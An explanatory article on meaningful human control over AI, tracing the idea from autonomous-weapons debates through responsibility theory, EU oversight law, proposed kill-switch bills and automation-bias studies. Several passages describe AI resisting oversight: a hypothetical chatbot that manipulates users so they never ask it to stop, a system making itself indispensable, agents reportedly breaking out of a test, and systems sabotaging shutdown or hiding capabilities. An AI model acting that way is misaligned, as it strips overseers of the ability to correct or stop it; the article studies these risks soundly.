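# Meaningful Human Control over AI, and the Case for Limiting Which Systems May Be Built

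## What the demand for meaningful human control means and where it came from

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should be able to understand, direct, restrict and stop an automated system well enough to answer for what it does. The phrase comes from a debate in the early 2010s about weapons that pick their own targets. Governments, campaigners and engineers have since applied it to cars, hospitals and, most recently, artificial intelligence as a whole. They agree on the principle far more than on its conditions, such as how much a person must know about the system and how quickly that person must be able to step in.

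That disagreement rests on a harder one about systems that may be unable to meet a requirement for control, however carefully people make and use them. Some people conclude that nobody should build those systems. Others think that engineers can build control in, or that lawmakers should regulate how people use a system rather than how they build it.

### Why "meaningful"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry had written in a 2011 doctrine note that once an unmanned aircraft could find targets and report them to a supervisor, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and would be legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war.

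The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a reply to these two statements. Article 36, named after the treaty article under which states review the legality of new weapons, is a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons. It complained that the minister's promise of "human control" excluded hardly anything, because nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person having set some parameters of its mission. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three requirements: the people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and the people who planned and launched it must be accountable for the outcome.

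Later that year, Article 36's memorandum *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) introduced the image now associated with the phrase, of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American think tank, put this person in a room with a light bulb. The weapon fires only when the person presses the button, so a human being has fired it, but without judging anything. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an enemy beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot knows the weapon and the situation and can decide whether this shot is lawful.

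Proposals differ on how much information a commander needs. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scientists and other scholars, demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area and some means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that commanders have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a thrown stone. They preferred the original proposal's standard of "adequate" information, which is more realistic but much vaguer. Article 36 (2016) accepted that the word "meaningful" does not settle the standard by itself. "Appropriate" or "effective" would be just as open until states specified what control consists of, and "meaningful" serves mainly to mark that control requires something more than pressing a button to fire.

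### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers already had terms for the human role in the "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives their usual definitions.

With a human *in* the loop, the machine can use force only on a human command. The American Predator drone, for example, helps to find targets, but a person makes the final decision to fire. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at American bases, works more or less this way, and its operators have about half a second to veto an attack. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine needs no further input once someone has switched it on. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons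 Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy, without an operator having to intervene.

These labels describe a person's position but indicate little about that person's power. The light-bulb operator is in the loop, and so is the operator of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, who has to accept or reject a recommendation almost at once. Human Rights Watch recognised this problem and classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

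A commander may also have some control over a weapon without approving each target. Some artillery shells search an area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. No person approves the particular target, but the commander has chosen the area and the search is short. That commander may have more control than the rushed supervisor of a faster machine, though Article 36 pointed out that a school bus can also have a warm engine. Article 36 argued that, in equally complex settings, operating independently over a larger area and for a longer time always means less control.

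### The responsibility gap

The concern about who is responsible for what a machine does is older than the phrase "meaningful human control." Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the widely accepted principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which means they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose differently. An ordinary machine has an operating manual that specifies what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results when the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no such manual.

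Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how easy each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Society can accept the loss of a rover, as it accepts other accidents. It is harder to accept another of his examples, in which a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Matthias argues that in these cases nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, a problem he calls the responsibility gap.

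Matthias dismissed the obvious remedy, having a person check the machine's decisions, in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Matthias reasoned that if an expert could stand beside every such machine, nobody would need the machine. The remaining options were to give up machines of this kind or live with the responsibility gap, and Matthias thought giving them up was unrealistic. Proposals to forbid certain AI systems reopen the option of giving machines up, but for a narrower class.

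Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that sending autonomous weapons to war is unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. Suppose that an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned; the machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the more the machine's choices are its own, Sparrow argues, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Requiring human approval of each strike would help for a time, but the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour removing human approval, because it slows the weapons down.

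Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose a "blank check" under which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would give us someone to blame, but it is doubtful that the blame would be fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that blaming someone who lacks the knowledge and capacity that criminal law normally requires may be unjust and hard to enforce in court.

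### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for control seldom say what they want it for, and that where a human belongs in the process depends on the purpose. For example, a general's signature might satisfy someone concerned with blame, but it does nothing for the soldiers in a column.

Someone who wants safety should put the human wherever measurement shows that doing so leads to the fewest harmful errors. That may be at the final decision or, against a swarm of drones, only at the decision to switch the defence on. It may even be away from the controls entirely. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that a self-driving car removes the problem of the drunk driver.

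Clearly allocating duties matters more for responsibility than having a person at the controls. Davidovic notes that strict liability, under which the owner pays for a malfunction regardless of fault, could serve some legal purposes. But a person can be morally blamed only if they had enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about when to rely on the system.

On most accounts, dignity requires that a human being make the final decision to kill, because letting a machine make it wrongs the victim even if the machine picks the correct target. Greater accuracy therefore cannot meet this requirement. If tests showed that a targeting system made fewer mistakes alone than with a person approving each strike, dignity would still be a reason to keep that person, even though removing them would be safer.

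Unlike the other concerns, humanity's say over its own future is not something an operator can secure. Abbink and colleagues distinguish individuals' control over a particular system from a society's control over how its technology develops. A country could have an alert, well-informed supervisor for every machine and still become dependent on them in a way its citizens never chose and could not reverse. Preventing that requires early public decisions about what to build and adopt. Davidovic describes a democratic purpose for human control on a smaller scale. For example, a prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score should be able to understand and challenge it.

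Davidovic also lists reassurance as a purpose of human control, though advocates rarely mention it. A backup driver who leaves the accident rate unchanged may still make pedestrians trust the car, and outsiders can easily mistake that reassurance for control.

### From attacks to AI in general

Diplomats took up the phrase quickly. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the UN Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless'* (2013). A year later it was a major theme when states held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why governments were more receptive to it than to a ban. Anyone can understand it without technical knowledge, its ambiguity let states with different positions use the same words,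 and it freed them from arguing over what counts as "autonomous", on which they had made little progress.

UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks" from the original wording, so that it was no longer clear what people were supposed to control. Those words mattered because an attack has a place, a time and an objective, and a commander can judge it as a unit. Article 36 held that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

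As the phrase spread, it became less tied to any such unit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars, citing a 2016 crash in which a driver died after the car's software mistook a white truck for sky. They proposed two design conditions, tracking and tracing, for systems of any kind. By 2024 Abbink and colleagues were introducing a handbook that also covered decision-support software and robots in medicine and care. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) demanded meaningful human control over AI systems generally. A few months later, in July 2026, Nobel laureates and others at a Vatican assembly called for a treaty to preserve it over nuclear launch systems, in a declaration that The Elders published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

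A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so an answer is perhaps a unit in the old sense. An agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little or no approval of each, may take many steps between instruction and result, and it is far from obvious which of them a person would have to judge.

### Type limits and conduct rules

Lawmakers who want to secure human control can write two kinds of rule. A *conduct rule* governs how a system behaves or how people use it, whatever its design. A *type limit* governs which systems anyone may build, based on their design, capability or training.

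Drug law bans some substances and regulates how others are used. American doctors may not prescribe heroin, however great the patient's need or careful the doctor. They may prescribe morphine, a close chemical relative, if they are registered to do so and have a legitimate medical purpose. An inspector enforcing the ban has to find out what the substance is, but enforcing the prescribing rules requires finding out what the doctor did with it and why. The ban rules out some good uses along with the bad (British doctors do prescribe heroin for severe pain), while the prescribing rules leave a dangerous drug in circulation and depend on doctors to obey them.

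In 2013, Article 36 proposed both a conduct rule for weapons, requiring that people control every attack, and a type limit, prohibiting fully autonomous weapons incompatible with that rule. Most of the later argument is about how the two relate. If no system of a given type could ever satisfy the conduct rule, using that type would already be unlawful, and the type limit only makes the prohibition apply earlier, at construction rather than use. If some systems of the type could satisfy the rule, the type limit forbids more than control requires. The amount of harm the first violation would do also matters a good deal. A medical board can strike off a doctor after one reckless prescription, but punishment after the fact is worth little if nobody can survive or undo the harm.

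There are four competing views on how to respond. Advocates of design think engineers can build even highly autonomous systems so that they respond to human reasons and their actions can be traced to a person who understands them. Advocates of legal oversight think the law should require that competent people supervise high-risk systems and have the authority to overrule or stop them. Advocates of type limits think people could never meaningfully control certain systems, and that nobody should build them. Advocates of regulating use and harm think the law should govern what people do with AI and make them pay for the damage, but leave them free to build what they like.

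## The view that control can be designed into a system

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the theory of "guidance control," one philosophical account of when people control their own actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to what people do through machines. The theory suits engineers because it locates control in the process that leads to an action, and engineers can design processes.

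Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it, provided the process behind the action meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, meaning that a person given a strong reason to act differently would usually notice it and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble across the street may know she should help and still be unable to leave the house, so we don't blame her for staying in. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she accepts that her choices affect others, who may fairly hold her to account for them. A brainwashed person's choices fail this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because he knew what he was relying on and can't shift the blame to it.

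Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system rather like the coin, as part of the process by which people act. They then turn the two conditions on a mind into conditions on the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the *tracking* condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury would have stood lower if the room had been colder. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would have done in other cases, so good results so far don't prove it. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was sorting the pictures by whether there was snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

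*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. This responsibility can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for the crash because they decided to drink before driving.

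Well-meaning organisations can easily fail this condition. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide responsibly when to use it. The commanders accept that duty but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Nobody both knows the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

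Neither condition requires a person to approve individual acts. A commander who understands a weapon and plans its use properly can be in control of it even if it selects targets on its own. The reasons that a system tracks also need not be its operator's. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, whatever its driver would prefer. People can also gain control by changing the machine's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if the city gives it a separate lane.

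Others disagree. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Liu and Xu (2025), in the review chapter *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI handle data entry alone but leave every final decision about surgical robots and weapons to a person. The best reply to them is the example of the light-bulb operator, who approves every shot without controlling anything. Still, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders today could meet the tracing condition by planning alone. Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge, among other things, how well it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

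### A hiring system, and four properties to check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe an employer that screens job applicants with automated video interviews. Software scores each recording by correlating facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice with traits such as creativity and willingness to learn. Its makers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and on their annual reviews. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists everyone above it for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them.

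Such a system could meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose the scores follow applicants' ability to do the job, and would do so whatever their accent or background. The makers know they never tested the software on applicants over fifty, and assume the employer will. The head of recruitment accepts that hiring is her responsibility, but believes the makers have tested the software on everyone. The software happens to work, but nobody is in a position to answer for it.

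Tracing can also hold while tracking fails. In this case, the head of recruitment has tested the software herself and knows that it marks down applicants who don't sound like the present staff. She uses it because it is cheap and is ready to answer for using it, so tracing holds. But if the reason that matters is whether someone can do the job, tracking fails, because a capable applicant with a different accent gets a low score.

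Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, wanted requirements that a development team could work with. They proposed four properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays inside it. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself, and this property adds the situations in which a system ought to operate. The employer would have to write down aims such as reducing discrimination, along with the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.
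2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. "Teamwork" may mean one thing to an applicant, another to the employer, and something else again in a model built from annual reviews.
3. People have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off the software's list without assessing anyone has the authority to overrule it but not the ability.
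4. Explicit links connect what the system does to people who know that they are responsible. Whoever sets the passing score should realise at the time that this is a moral decision, and anyone who later looks into a rejection should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

The hiring software as described does badly on the last three properties. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks even one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may not be either. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case. A team can therefore use the list to reject a design but not to certify one.

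### Which reasons, and whose

The head of recruitment who knowingly uses biased software raises a difficulty for the account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who, for military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, the biased software tracks the head of recruitment's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. An engineer told to build software that "tracks the relevant reasons" might still not know what to build.

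The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, a co-author of the four properties, argues that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is a state of mind that moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Much of the engineering work has taken tracking to mean tracking people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake if the account is to rest on guidance control. A drug addict who acts on a craving is acting on a motivating reason, but she lacks control because she can't act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. So a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons.

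That settles which reasons matter, but makes it harder to say whose they are. Some advocates use tracking to find the responsible person, because they think whoever's reasons the system follows is in control of it. This works for motivating reasons, which are states of mind and so belong to particular people. But on many moral theories, normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. For a utilitarian, if fairer scores would make people happier, that is as much a reason for the software's makers as for the employer, so the system's response to it doesn't identify either of them as responsible. An advocate could reject those moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and justify the account another way. Veluwenkamp prefers that tracking require only that the system respond to the reasons and facts that really matter, and that tracing alone determine who is responsible.

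With this repair, the biased software fails tracking, because saving money doesn't justify marking candidates down for their accents, and tracing still leads to the head of recruitment. That verdict seems more sensible, but engineers can no longer just ask an employer what she wants. They must establish what she has good reason to want, which means taking sides on disputed questions of fairness.

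### Putting the conditions to work

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws nine principles from work on weapons, cars and medicine, and maps the people who can influence a system by how close they are to it. The user is closest, perhaps along with a remote supervisor. Designers and the people who train users are further away, followed by regulators and society. Users control the system better as they gain experience, and designers can update it. One of the nine principles, redundancy, is new to the theory and is meant to keep a single failure from ending in catastrophe. Tracing fits this map well because it concerns a chain of people. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, since someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

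Other researchers have tried to measure control as people experience it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake traffic on a two-lane road in a simulator. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, so the drivers could only steer. On each of eight automated drives, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver hadn't intervened. On half of these drives, the driver and the automation steered together, with both applying force to the wheel. On the rest, the automation disengaged when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. Afterwards the drivers rated statements based on the four properties, such as whether the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt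 that the car had understood them.

George and colleagues present this as an early trial of their method, with young volunteers from one university. Two features limit what the trial can show about control. The ratings record how much control drivers felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The experimenters also warned everyone beforehand that the automation might cause collisions, which put participants in a very different state of mind from drivers whose cars have worked perfectly for months.

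The four properties also appear in software engineering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write programs, uses the third to argue that accountability should match actual control. It also cites a 2025 study that applied tracking and tracing to 103 Tesla users and found gaps between what drivers expected of the car and what it did. According to the guide, this method locates failures but does not produce a compliance score.

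Agents are harder to control, because a person who supervises every step loses the benefit of having one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She would save little time if she approved each reply, but if she only checked the general pattern now and then, she might learn only afterwards that the agent had been sending unpublished results to journalists. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out rules, values and when the agent must hand a matter back to her. She would later inspect the agent's logs and revise the agenda.

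The agenda is meant to capture what Baum and colleagues call distal reasons, the plans and values behind many separate actions. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A human secretary learns such plans and values from colleagues and conversation. The agent lacks this background, so its user has to state them explicitly.

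An agenda can cover only what its author foresaw or what the agent recognises as a reason to ask. Baum and colleagues expect failures, including badly chosen rules, rules that the agent doesn't follow and careless inspection. They argue that the group leader must answer for the outcome even if she isn't at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. This is hard to reconcile with Matthias's principle that people are responsible only for what they could control. The arrangement may still be fair, because owing others an explanation is a lighter burden than deserving blame. But an explanation is worth much less when the agent's mistake is irreversible.

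### Control as a loop

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin with what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because it is certain to happen anyway.

Anyone in control has to be able to set and change goals, and needs a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and then reads the temperature again. The loop also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which researchers in cybernetics call requisite variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature too rarely lacks this capacity, as does a heater too weak for a blizzard. Finally, the goals of a system's parts have to fit the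 goals of the whole.

Thinking about the loop makes it easier to notice that the employer in the hiring example gets no feedback about the capable people its software rejects. The employer wants capable and more diverse staff, but it sees only how the people it hires turn out, so it can't detect its worst mistakes. Human screeners leave the same blind spot, though they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants would help the employer find and correct these mistakes.

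On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if litigants flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts. Control is also relative to a person or group, so the employer may have it while the applicants do not. But the definition does not include responsibility. If a company reliably got what it wanted from a system that nobody was in a position to answer for, Chin and colleagues would have to say that the company was in control.

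### Knowing when to say stop

The most drastic intervention is to switch a system off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show mathematically why it isn't enough for a system to obey a command to stop. They imagine a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might ignore requests to stop, but it might also obey any such request while steering the conversation so that people never make one.

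Suppose that continuing the chat is worth 1 to half of the users and −2 to the other half, while stopping is worth 0 to everyone. If users can tell which group they are in, and those in the second group leave, the chatbot is worth ½ to users on average. If it persuades everyone to stay, without disobeying anyone, the average falls to −½.

Carey and Everitt call a person *vigilant* if they ask the system to stop whenever, given the information they have, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. They may ask more often than that. In symbols, H = 0 is a request to stop, U is the value of the outcome to the person, U₀ is the value it would have if the system stopped, and x is the person's information. The person is vigilant if, for any x,

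E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] ⟹ H = 0

where E is the expected value given how the system actually behaves. Now let C = 0 mean that the person is vigilant, and S = 0 that the system has stopped, together with any other agents it has set to work. A system has *shutdown instructability* if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the system would certainly stop if someone gave the command, even in situations where nobody in fact would.
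- It ensures vigilance: P(C = 0) = 1. The system never uses threats, deception or silence to keep the person from asking it to stop when they should.
- It is cautious: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping it leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level that counts as 0.

Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable, for example by running a power grid that would fail without it, and then even a vigilant person would have no reason to stop it.

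Any system that meets all three conditions does its user no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant user says stop and the obedient system stops. The user's expected utility, E[U], is therefore at least as high as it would be if the system always stopped, E[U₀]. Caution ensures that E[U₀] is at least zero, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0.

A system that works out for itself when it ought to stop can fail its users when their wishes change, though it may seem simpler to build. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and disregards their commands, but infers their values correctly and shuts down whenever that is best for them. It serves them well until they want it to do as they say. Carey and Everitt prove that only a system that obeys its user and ensures that the user is vigilant will remain at least as good as shutdown under any change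 in the user's wishes that doesn't make the user less vigilant.

The guarantee is exact, but engineers have no general way to achieve it. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person, and anyone who could fully specify that could build a system that simply pursued it. It is also unclear what shutdown means for a system that has passed its work on to others. The definition could even permit a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person could still be right to let it continue.

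A stop button gives a person control only if they can tell when to press it, and experiments on human overseers give reason to doubt that people usually can.

### A test that some systems might have to fail

The design view sets a test for control and rules out no type of system in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 would fail it if they started attacks unsupervised on an ordinary battlefield. They left open that highly autonomous weapons might one day pass, given better technology and training and suitable limits on use. Because their conditions apply to a machine together with the people and rules around it, the same machine can be under control in one place but not in another. A limit on types of system based only on their design would ignore that difference.

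But the same conditions could support a limit on which types of system may be built. If nobody could understand what a system was able to do, nobody could meet the tracing condition, and training and record-keeping would not help. If a system could reliably sway the people who decide whether to stop it, its makers could not count on those people to be vigilant. Showing that a whole class of systems must fail in these ways in every setting would take facts about those systems as well as a definition of control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre lists five requirements for control of his own and argues that some advanced agents could not meet them. To answer him, an advocate of design would need to explain how to build such an agent so that it did.

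## Laws that require human oversight, and how well people oversee machines

The European Union's AI Act lets companies build and sell almost any AI system as long as people can oversee the risky ones. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, and regulates most other systems according to their intended use. A system is "high-risk" if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its maker intends it for certain uses in eight sensitive areas, including policing, education and hiring. Article 14 sets out how people must be able to oversee a high-risk system.

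### What Article 14 requires

The first three paragraphs of the article require the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Oversight must match the system's autonomy, its risks and the setting. The maker must build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

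The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Software that scores job applicants from video interviews would be high-risk, so the maker would have to enable the employer's head of recruitment to:

1. Understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. She would need to know, for instance, that nobody had tested it on applicants over fifty.
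2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence speaks against it.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that the applicant has a 70% chance of doing well in the job, or only that they did better than 70% of the other applicants.
4. Decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
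5. Intervene, or stop the software with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy with hiring software, because little happens if the list comes out a day late.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

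Article 26 also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't say how many of the software's mistakes an overseer should catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether it is enough to make overseers aware of automation bias, when much of the bias comes from how a system is designed and where people use it.

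None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

### Article 22 and the token human

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer who let software reject applicants without anyone reviewing their applications would normally violate this right. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly consented to by the person affected. Where the employer relies on a contract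 or consent, the applicant can still demand that a person intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an employer might try to avoid it by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every rejection. Guidance from European data protection authorities rules this out by requiring that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA supplied only a score, and the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A score that in practice determines who gets a job interview might well count as one too. Britain rewrote its version of the rule in 2025 and now treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful"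 involvement in it.

### Proposals for a kill switch

Article 14 gives a stop button to whoever uses the system. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed giving one to their governments as well.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off all its users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours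 and later go to court, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include some events that may not have harmed anyone yet, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down or hiding its capabilities from those monitoring it.

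According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it probably would not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

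Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that incident, though the published draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes two better objections there. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough, and he fears that companies would do the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The first objection seems stronger, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and an agent can do damage in minutes. Still, the bill would make companies keep a working way to stop their own systems, which they could use without waiting for the government.

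In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Data centres would have had to install the equipment for this and hold regular drills, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords, as a last resort to protect critical national infrastructure.

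The government rejected it in September 2026. It said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. That objection is fair for an attack from abroad but weaker for a system running in a British data centre, the case Sobel's version covered. In October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

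The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since set a much broader aim. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants to use Britain's year leading the G20 to secure human control "at every level" of AI development. He also told MPs that the country's AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

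### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Psychologists have studied how well people notice a machine's mistakes since the 1990s, when the main concern was aircraft cockpits.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to watch gauges during a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer that pointed out events and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, and the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, against 97% for students without it. When it recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

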